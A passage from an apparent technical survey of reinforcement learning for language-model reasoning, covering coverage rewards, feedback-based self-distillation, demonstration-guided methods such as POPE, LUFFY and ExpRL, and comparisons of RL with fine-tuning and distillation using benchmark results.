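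However, coverage is a very weak indicator of how close an attempt came to success. Yang and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed attempts, with one higher-coverage and one lower-coverage attempt in each pair, and let the model continue them all for up to 25 more steps. It then succeeded in 11 of the higher-coverage attempts and 8 of the lower-coverage ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When coverage was rewarded all the time, GRPO scored 68.3% on ALFWorld, lower than without the coverage reward. Multiplying the coverage bonus by 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.3 also gave lower scores than GiGPO alone.

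The model in these experiments also had some success before training, completing 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks overall. It completed none of the tasks that involved putting away two objects, but ordinary GiGPO still raised its success rate on them to 76.4%, presumably because practice on other tasks helped. Coverage raised it further, to 90.9%.

The method needs an environment with states that a model can revisit. It would be hard to apply to a written solution to a mathematics problem, because each new sentence changes the text, even if the reasoning returns to an earlier point.

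### Error messages and other written feedback

A checker can often provide more information than pass or fail. If a program crashes, the error message may identify the faulty line, and a failed test can show which input caused the problem. DELTA added failed tests to the end of a wrong answer and let the model continue. It combined this with experience replay, which adds earlier successful attempts to later groups.

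With replay alone, the sudden rise in success came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. Adding the feedback made the rise come even earlier but made training less stable. Sometimes the model saw which tests had failed and still wrote the same wrong program. Replay also can't produce a first success, because it needs one to repeat.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which turns feedback into a score for each token. Suppose the model writes a program that crashes because a loop runs one step past the end of a list. With the error message in its prompt, the model may give a lower probability to the token that set the wrong limit and a higher one to the correct token. Training uses the model as its own teacher, moving its predictions without the message towards its predictions with it.

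Feedback can provide a useful signal even when every attempt fails, but only if the model can use it to identify a better choice. The message "wrong answer" alone may not help much.

Another weakness of SDPO is that, unlike GRPO, it doesn't naturally concentrate on problems of intermediate difficulty. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* identifies this weakness and proposes weighting problems by their pass rates. If a pass rate of zero also meant a weight of zero, the model could again be unable to learn from the hardest problems.

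## Using demonstrations to make the first successes possible

A worked solution can lead a model to its first success even if the model never learns to copy it. Developers can show the model the start of the solution and let it finish, add the whole solution to the model's own attempts, or use it only to grade those attempts.

A training problem in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) shows why such help can matter. It asks for the smallest number $\lambda$ for which this holds for all positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$:

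$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=0}^{k}a_{i+j}^2}}\le\lambda.$$

Here $n\ge 4k$, and the sequence wraps round, so $a_{n+1}$ is $a_1$ again. In the smallest case, $n=4$ and $k=1$, the sum has four terms. If all four numbers are equal, each term is $1/\sqrt2$ and the sum is 2.83. The numbers 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 give 2.99, and sequences that shrink faster come as close to 3 as we like. The answer is 3 in this case and $n-k$ in general. A model that starts from equal numbers, a natural choice, will probably settle on a wrong answer, but trying a rapidly shrinking sequence would get it most of the way to the right one.

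### Starting near the end

Researchers used demonstrations as starting points well before reasoning models existed. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull to reach the first key, and earns no points on the way. Random play almost never reaches the key. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI overcame this problem with one recording of a human player.

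They restored the game to a moment near the end of the recording and trained their program to play on from there, using ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score. Once the program matched or beat the human's score for the rest of the recording in 20% of its tries, they moved the start slightly earlier. They repeated this until the program could play from the beginning. It scored 74,500 points, compared with the human's 71,500. They never trained it to copy the player's moves, so it could find better ones.

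Starting near the end of a demonstration gets around the difficulty with long chains of steps. A program that gets each action right half the time will almost never complete 20 in a row, but it succeeds half the time if it starts one action before the end. Once it has mastered that action, it can start two actions before the end and still succeed about half the time, because only one action is new. In a toy task of this kind, Salimans and Chen found that training time grew with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

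The same approach works with text. For the inequality, a developer could first give the model everything except the last step of a solution, then everything except the last two. A method called R³ does this. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on up to 1,000 hard problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 26.6% after training with R³, compared with 24.5% after plain RLVR on the same training problems.

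### Giving the model the opening

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the model one fixed opening of a solution for each problem instead of a moving start. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They cut a human-written solution to each problem at evenly spaced points and looked for the shortest opening from which the model reached the right answer at least once. If no opening worked, they chose a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

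They then ran GRPO on an equal mixture of problems with and without openings. When a problem had an opening, they instructed the model to study this partial solution and continue from where it stopped. Training reinforced only what the model wrote itself, so the model never learned to predict the opening directly.

For the inequality, the opening gives the sum a name, suggests looking for a lower bound on $\lambda$, and sets $a_i=x^{i-1}$ for small $x$. The model still has to work out that, as $x$ shrinks, the first $n-k$ terms approach 1 and the rest approach 0.

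The table shows results without openings in the prompt. The hard set consists of the 256 training problems, and HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
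| Hard and 256 easy problems, with openings | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, with openings | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems produced most of the gain in pass@1, even though the model had failed each of them 128 times. A model that solves a problem 0.6% of the time has an almost even chance of failing it 128 times in a row, so the model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally. The openings added only 2 points to pass@1 but nearly 10 to pass@16, which suggests that they mainly helped the model solve additional problems.

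### Why easy problems can get in the way

Adding 1,000 easy problems to plain training cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning tends to keep improving on problems where it already earns reward while its progress on others stalls.

Easy problems can dominate the updates. If each problem had one adjustable score that controlled its pass rate $p$, the gradient of the pass rate with respect to that score would be $p(1-p)$. This is 0.21 for a problem with a 30% pass rate and 0.001 for one with a 0.1% pass rate, a difference of about 210 times. Real problems share parameters, so an update that favours the easy problem can also make the model less likely to solve the hard one. Qu and colleagues found that a model learned a hard problem more slowly when they added one unrelated easy problem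 to its training than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

This fits with the path-finding experiment, where small graphs did help with large ones. Those small graphs required the same method as the large ones, whereas an arbitrary easy mathematics problem may have little in common with a hard one. Openings give the hard problems some successes, which makes the updates less lopsided.

Qu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for more random output and optimizing pass@k directly. Neither method made more of the hard problems solvable than plain training did.

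### How the skill carries over

To solve the inequality from scratch, a model has to think of a shrinking sequence and then finish the argument. Suppose it thinks of the sequence in one attempt in 500 and finishes correctly in 2% of those attempts. Its pass rate is one in 25,000. If practice with openings raises the 2% to 60%, the pass rate becomes one in 833, even if the model thinks of the sequence no more often. RLVR on the problem without an opening is then more likely to find a complete solution and reinforce all of it, including the idea of using the sequence.

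The model's tendency to revisit earlier steps also seems to help. When it restates part of the opening in its own words and then solves the problem, training reinforces the restatement too. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It became better at problems with openings but worse at problems without them.

After ordinary POPE training, the model tackled the bare inequality problem by considering what happens if the following numbers are much smaller than $a_i$, though it didn't write down the exact sequence from the opening. After training with the instruction not to repeat, it set all the numbers equal instead. This is a single example, but it agrees with the overall scores.

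Showing the model more of a solution doesn't always help it more. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, compared giving the model the shortest useful opening of each solution with giving it the first quarter. The shortest opening gave the best results. With the first quarter, the share of unsolved problems fell no faster than in training without any help.

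### Correcting for the help

Succeeding with an opening as a hint is still a different goal from succeeding without one. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can choose between two methods. Suppose the first always works with a hint but never without one, while the second works 40% of the time either way. Training on prompts with the hint favours the first method, even though only the second can work without it.

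On hard MATH problems, the model's average reward rose from 0.091 with none of the reference solution in the prompt to 0.790 with all of it. This gap measures how much the solution helps while it is in the prompt, not how much the model learns from it.

Off-Context GRPO keeps the helped attempts but gives less credit to whatever depended on the help. If $x$ is the bare problem and $g(x)$ is the problem with its opening, it weights each token $y_t$ by

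$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the attempt. If the opening raised a token's probability from 2% to 80%, the token's weight is 0.025. A token that is equally likely with or without the opening keeps its full weight.

An exact correction would use the corresponding ratio for whole responses. Averaged over successful attempts, that ratio is $p/q$, where $p$ is the pass rate without help and $q$ is the pass rate with it. If $p=0.001$ and $q=0.5$, successes are 500 times as frequent, but each counts for only 1/500 as much on average. The average update is then $\nabla p$, as in ordinary RLVR, and still contains the factor $p$. Help can make this update less noisy, but it can't make it large on a problem that the model almost never solves alone. Off-Context GRPO instead weights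 each token separately, so a successful solution can keep most of its credit even if one early step depended heavily on the opening.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method by training on 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. On three other math problem sets, pass@1 averaged 27.8% after plain GRPO, 30.3% after their version of POPE and 31.7% after Off-Context GRPO. POPE and Off-Context GRPO tied on pass@16, at 51.4%. On the training problems, POPE was slightly ahead of Off-Context GRPO on pass@1 (6.8% against 6.2%) but behind on pass@16 (13.2% against 14.8%).

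The correction may matter more for small models. At both 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, two of the three uncorrected methods had a lower average pass@1 than plain GRPO, though one of them was only 0.1 points behind at the larger size. Off-Context GRPO stayed ahead at both sizes. But each method had only one training run at these sizes.

### Mixing in whole solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further with LUFFY, a method that trains the model on the text of the solution. Each group contains one solution from DeepSeek-R1 and seven of the model's own attempts. Because the R1 solution is always correct, the group contains one success even when all seven attempts fail.

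LUFFY subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the R1 solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the R1 solution gets only +0.125, and if all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The model therefore imitates R1 most on problems it can't solve, and less as its success rate rises.

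Putting a solution in the group doesn't guarantee that the model learns its unusual steps. In the basic version of this update, the push on a demonstrated token with probability $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is tiny for an unlikely token. For the inequality, training would reinforce the routine algebra and almost ignore the choice of a shrinking sequence. LUFFY multiplies the push by

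$$\frac{0.1}{(\pi+0.1)^2},$$

which is 8.3 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.28 for one with a probability of 50%. The factor never exceeds 10, so a one-in-a-million token still gets very little. SFT gives such a token almost the strongest possible push, since its push is proportional to $1-\pi$.

Yan and colleagues used LUFFY to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems with R1 solutions. The model averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% after plain RLVR on the same problems. SFT on the R1 solutions followed by reinforcement learning reached 48.2% but used about 70% more GPU time than LUFFY. The gap between LUFFY and plain RLVR was wider for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems, where the reward fell to zero with plain RLVR but kept rising with LUFFY.

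### Rewarding each step

Supervised Reinforcement Learning, the method that Deng and colleagues compared with R³, turns an expert's solution into a series of smaller tasks. In each task, the model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons privately, and writes the next step. For the inequality, it might see everything up to the choice of sequence and have to write the step that works out the limit.

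The reward is the similarity between the model's step and the expert's:

$$R=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two steps and $M$ is the length of the passages they share. If the expert's step has 100 characters, the model's has 140, and 90 of them match, the reward is 180/240, or 0.75. The private reasoning doesn't count, so the model can find its own way to each step. Attempts usually get different scores even if none would lead to the right answer, which gives GRPO something to compare.

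With the same R1 solutions as before, this method averaged 27.6%. Adding RLVR afterwards raised the average to 28.3%, compared with 24.5% for RLVR alone. Part of that average comes from AIME scores based on one answer per problem, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Averages over 32 attempts per problem are more reliable. On those, the combined method beat RLVR alone by 2.2 points on AIME 2024, 1.2 on AIME 2025 and 0.1 on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Rewarding the similarity of the whole solution at once gave an overall average of 25.9%, so splitting it into steps seems to have helped.

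The method needs solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and a model good enough to write a sensible next step. Similarity in wording is also a crude measure of quality, because a valid proof of the inequality by another route could earn a low reward, and a step copied with one wrong sign could earn a high one.

### Hiding the solution from the model

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference solution only to a judge, which is a copy of the base model. The model attempts each problem without seeing the solution. The judge then compares each attempt with the solution and scores its progress from 1 to 5, which ExpRL rescales to run from 0 to 1.

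For the inequality, an attempt that uses only equal numbers might earn 0, while one that uses a shrinking sequence but gets the limit wrong might earn 0.5. Both answers are wrong, but training can now favour the second attempt. Another version scores the attempt at several points and rewards each segment for how much it raises the score.

ExpRL is a form of mid-training that prepares a model for ordinary RLVR. Xiang and colleagues ran it on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts, then continued training with rewards only for correct final answers. The comparison model was trained with ordinary RLVR in both stages.

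| Test, pass@1 | RLVR in both stages | ExpRL, whole attempts scored | ExpRL, segments scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 56.0% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| AIME 2026 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 42.9% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 35.3% | 37.9% | 35.7% |

The judge relies heavily on the reference solution. On mathematics problems, a judge with 4 billion parameters had an average error rate of 18% when given the right solution, 39% when given no solution, and 50% when given a solution to a different problem, which is no better than chance. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters was close to chance even with the right solution.

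In a separate run that mixed mathematics, science and programming, the 4-billion-parameter judge successfully graded an 8-billion-parameter model. But ordinary RLVR did better on programming after this first stage, scoring 55% on LiveCodeBench against ExpRL's 42%. Running a program tests it more directly than comparing it with a reference does, and a correct program can look very different from the expert's.

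### Learning without an answer checker

Tasks such as writing an analytical report have expert examples but no program that can mark an answer right or wrong. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) proposes a method for such tasks, called RARO, that uses expert answers without the reasoning behind them. Directly maximizing the probability of an expert's answer would be impractical for a model that reasons first, because it would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to that answer.

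RARO instead uses GRPO to train one model in two roles together. As the policy, the model reasons and answers the question. As the critic, it is given the policy's answer and the expert's, unlabeled, and either guesses which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for guessing correctly, the policy gets one when the critic guesses wrong, and each can get partial credit for a tie.

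For the inequality, the critic might have to choose between $n-k$ and $n/\sqrt{k+1}$, where the second is the value when the numbers are equal. To choose well, it may have to solve much of the problem itself. As the critic improves, the policy has to write better answers to fool it.

RARO still needs some early successes. If the critic identifies the expert's answer every time, all the policy's attempts earn zero and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Letting the critic declare a tie makes this less likely, and the researchers found this option crucial to performance.

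RARO's reported accuracy was 13.7 points higher than that of the best alternative without a checker on a version of Countdown, and 8.2 points higher on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. In poetry writing, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's. RARO did slightly worse than RLVR on Countdown, so its advantage is that it works where RLVR can't.

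### Who can supply the solutions

The methods need very different amounts of expert work, and some need no human expert.

| Method | Demonstrations | Who wrote them | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1 recording | A human player | Game score |
| POPE | 256 solutions | People | Correct final answer |
| Off-Context GRPO | 595 solutions | Reference solutions from MATH | Correct final answer |
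| LUFFY | 45,000 solutions | DeepSeek-R1 | Correct final answer |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | Up to 1,000 solutions | DeepSeek-R1 | Similarity to expert steps |
| ExpRL, mixed subjects | 4,001 solutions | Reference solutions from existing datasets | Judge's score |
| RARO | One expert answer per question | Experts, such as published poets | Critic's choice |

In methods that use worked solutions, an answer key can't replace the expert. Plain RLVR already uses an answer key, and knowing that the answer is $n-k$ doesn't show the model that it should try a shrinking sequence. But a key is useful for filtering a teacher's solutions. Yan and colleagues used one to discard R1 solutions with wrong answers.

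A stronger model can often provide the demonstrations instead of an expert. LUFFY and Supervised Reinforcement Learning used demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, and the earlier version of POPE worked with openings from Gemini 2.5 Pro for 495 problems and with human openings for 165. But many of the problems in the human set were too hard even for strong commercial models at the time, and a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to get demonstrations from.

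Human solutions are easier to find than to imitate, because they usually leave out the search that produced them. The written solution to the inequality goes straight to the sequence $1, x, x^2,\dots$ without showing failed attempts or explaining where the sequence came from. A model that learns by exploring, checking and backtracking gets no example of how to do so. Qu and colleagues couldn't get LUFFY to train stably on their human solutions, and SFT on the same solutions left pass@1 on the hard set at only 2%. Full records of an expert's thinking might work better, but Qu and colleagues consider them too expensive to collect.

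Openings and hidden references let the model learn without imitating human text, but they work only if the model can use what the solution contains. Qu and colleagues expect that some problems will require knowledge the model doesn't have. In those cases an opening may not help, and the model may have to train on the solution itself.

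## Comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning and distillation

Training directly on a solution works even when the model's starting probability of producing it is too low for reinforcement learning to make progress. The supervised fine-tuning loss on a demonstrated answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The loss is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million, so it is largest for answers the model would almost never sample.

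If a single adjustable score controls $p$, reinforcement learning follows a slope of $p(1-p)$, as before, while SFT follows a slope of $1-p$. If each step adds the slope to the score, SFT raises $p$ from one in a million to 50% in about 15 steps. Reinforcement learning would need about a million steps, even if it could calculate its slope exactly without waiting for a success.

A real solution has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its loss is the sum of their losses. The student already predicts most of the tokens well, so most of the loss comes from a few surprising ones. Some of these belong to key steps, and others to the teacher's turns of phrase. Learning to predict one solution also doesn't guarantee that the student can solve a similar problem.

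### R1-Zero and the cold start

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to do without demonstrations of long reasoning. DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipped SFT, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and science problems. It prompted the model to reason before answering and based rewards only on the answer and its format. This training produced R1-Zero and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

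Early successes were common. Each group had 16 attempts, and for a problem with a pass rate of 15.6%, 93% of such groups would include at least one success. The whole run included about 5.3 million attempts.

DeepSeek pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the mathematics and code included a lot of worked reasoning. DeepSeek says this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason at length without a separate stage of demonstrations, although its pretraining data included demonstrations of other kinds.

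DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. Because Qwen2-Math-7B predates reasoning models, their long solutions can't explain the gain, although shorter worked solutions in its training data might have helped. Two other small models that DeepSeek tried, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, never improved meaningfully on AIME. Qwen2-Math's specialized pretraining may explain the difference.

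R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on "cold-start data", thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning, followed by a second round of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
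|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| After cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| After first reinforcement learning stage | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations took the base model most of the way to R1-Zero's AIME score. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the remaining gap to the small size of the cold-start set in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning then closed most of that gap. The finished R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so the demonstrations helped more with programming, readability and following instructions than with competition mathematics.

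### Searching or copying at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek also compared the two kinds of training on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
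|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

These scores were impressive in early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. The distilled model benefited from a search already done by a model twenty times its size, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had to do its own. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to train R1. It shows that distillation is a better use of a small developer's computing than reinforcement learning when a strong teacher is available, but not that distillation could have produced the teacher.

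Better reinforcement learning recipes didn't close the gap with distillation. DAPO, the open system that discards uninformative groups, reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same 32-billion-parameter base in about half as many steps, but that was still more than 20 points below distillation. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the same pattern across several projects, in which distilling a large trained model's reasoning into smaller models is cheaper and more effective than training them with reinforcement learning.

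### A thousand demonstrations

Distillation can also work with far fewer examples. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 carefully chosen problems with detailed solutions, and the model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Gemini model, and the score on the same test rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop too early raised the score to 56.7%.

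A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics, so the usual interpretation is that they bring out abilities the model already has. If so, the same examples should help a weaker model much less. Ye and colleagues tried them on an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, and it reached only 9.2%. The two models are the same size, so what the newer one had learned before seeing the examples must account for most of the difference.

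Qwen2.5 might have seen the test itself during that earlier learning, because the AIME 2024 problems were public for months before it came out. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with their tests, but this can't remove anything the model saw in pretraining. Tests released after a model was trained are a better control. R1 scored 75% on an AIME 2025 exam released after its training, only slightly below its 79.8% on AIME 2024. Memorized answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for R1's score, but this is only weak evidence about Qwen's.

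Training on a small set of demonstrations can even beat reinforcement learning from the same base model, according to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025). The distilled model more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress. A model could learn these habits from a few hundred examples, since each long solution shows them many times.

### New habits or new knowledge

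Yue and colleagues credited their distilled model's wider coverage to new reasoning patterns from its teacher. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested whether such patterns are enough to widen coverage. They sampled 256 attempts at each MATH training problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept only the problems it solved at least once. They then fine-tuned it on up to four correct solutions per problem, written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The student could learn the teacher's reasoning patterns from this data, but it saw no solutions to problems it had failed in all 256 attempts.

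Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model overtook it when both had many attempts. A public model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, starting from the same base, stayed ahead throughout. On AIME 2025, the distilled model solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and no more with 512.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it brings new knowledge. But the two students also differed in other ways. DeepSeek's student learned from a stronger teacher and from 800,000 examples, while the other had fewer than 30,000, and DeepSeek's examples probably included much harder problems. Any of these differences could have widened its coverage. The result fits the unlocking interpretation of small demonstration sets, since new habits alone improved accuracy and little else.

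They also argue that both reinforcement learning and the habits-only training sacrifice performance on the hardest problems. The base model had solved 18 test problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. Of these, 3 went unsolved after reinforcement learning, 7 after the habits-only training, and 2 after DeepSeek's distillation. If the 18 were spread evenly between one and four successes, two or three would go unsolved by chance if the base model tried again with the same number of attempts. Only the 7 looks like a real loss, and even that could be luck if the base model had solved most of the 18 only once.

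To separate the effect of the training method from that of the text it uses, Kim and colleagues ran a further experiment. They fine-tuned the base model on its own correct solutions, then repeated this with correct solutions from a version trained by reinforcement learning.

| Training | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| SFT on the base model's solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
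| Reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| SFT on the trained model's solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions mostly helped with problems it had already seen, while fine-tuning it on correct solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning gave nearly the whole benefit of that training. The gain came from the better solutions, which the model had found through reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues say the base model couldn't produce such solutions at all, but they used at most eight correct ones per problem, and a sample that small could easily have missed rare solutions of the same quality. Reinforcement learning also draws new attempts as the model improves, whereas the fine-tuning on the base model's own solutions used a single batch from the original model.

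### Counting distinct solutions

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared how varied different models' solutions were. They drew 256 responses to each problem from base, reinforcement-learning, distilled and combined models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then grouped responses with similar wording and counted the right and wrong groups.

Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct solutions, both right and wrong. Distillation added distinct right solutions but kept many of the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning after distillation then removed wrong solutions, which would explain why developers commonly use the two in that order.

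The number of distinct correct solutions increases after distillation partly because the model is right more often. A model that is right 10% of the time gives about 26 correct responses in 256, so it can have at most about 26 distinct correct solutions, while a model that is right half the time can have about 128. This makes the reinforcement learning result more convincing, because those models gave more correct responses but still had fewer distinct correct solutions.

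Matsutani and colleagues also sorted sentences into 2,000 types of step and ranked them by how often each model used them. Use fell roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, while distillation made it about a third as steep. If the hundredth most common type of step was originally a tenth as frequent as the most common, it would become about 1/300 as frequent after reinforcement learning and about half as frequent after distillation.

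The models were not trained on matched data, so some of the contrast may come from the data. The trajectory results still held when the small model was fine-tuned on s1's 1,000 problems with one solution each. The method also measures wording more than reasoning, and two accounts of the same proof can be worded quite differently.

### What changes inside the model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild trained models from their base models. They sorted a trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its internal activity.

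A hybrid of the base and trained models was then run on a problem. When both models gave the same next token the highest probability, the hybrid used that token. Otherwise, the trained model's activity determined the kind of step to take, and the base model generated the next token with the vector for that kind of step added. For example, if the base model scored 40%, the trained model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would recover three-quarters of the gain from training.

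For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain on average while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, they recovered 11%, with essentially none for the two smallest and 15% to 20% for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

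The first conclusion is well supported, at least on the three mathematics tests used, because a dozen vectors can't hold many solutions. The second is weaker, because a low score shows only that this method couldn't reproduce what the model learned. Distilled models imitate another model's style, and a few vectors may be unable to reproduce that style even where the underlying reasoning is familiar.

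*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) examined attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. During SFT, many heads became newly active on competition problems, and most stayed active. During GRPO, fewer heads switched on and off as the reward rose and fell. The function of these heads is less clear. Disabling the new ones in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, while doing the same in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score.

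### A few decisive tokens

Several groups, including Akgül and colleagues (2026), have found that a trained model's choices at a small share of tokens account for most of its advantage. In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined those choices in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's.

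This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so 4% is about 250 choices per response. Each choice affects everything the base model writes afterwards.

The first word alone had a surprisingly large effect. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, raised its score to 13.2%. Also using the base model's own most likely token at the later points where the two models disagreed raised the score to 14.7%. The rest of the gain required the trained model's choices.

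In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of those choices were ordinary changes of wording, and words like "Wait" made up only a tiny share. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the score to 4.5%, so a pause to check seems to help only at the right moment. Inserting the word had helped in s1, but that model had already learned from long solutions, and the word was added only when the model was about to stop.

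Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether training only makes a model's already likely responses more likely. They sampled from the base model with each response's probability raised to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another became sixteen times as likely. This added about two points on MATH-500, compared with 13 from reinforcement learning, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The rewards evidently supplied information about which choices work that the base model's probabilities didn't contain, at least within the study's 8,192-token limit.

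The mixture of models also kept more variety. Within 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the useful choices can come without the usual loss of coverage. The mixture is a third system with its own abilities, so its result doesn't show that the trained model had found new solutions.

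### What imitation costs

SFT strongly raises the probability of unlikely tokens, which can damage what a model already does well. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long mathematics solutions, the model often replaced a few lines of algebra with a long, roundabout solution, and it newly failed more problems than it newly solved.

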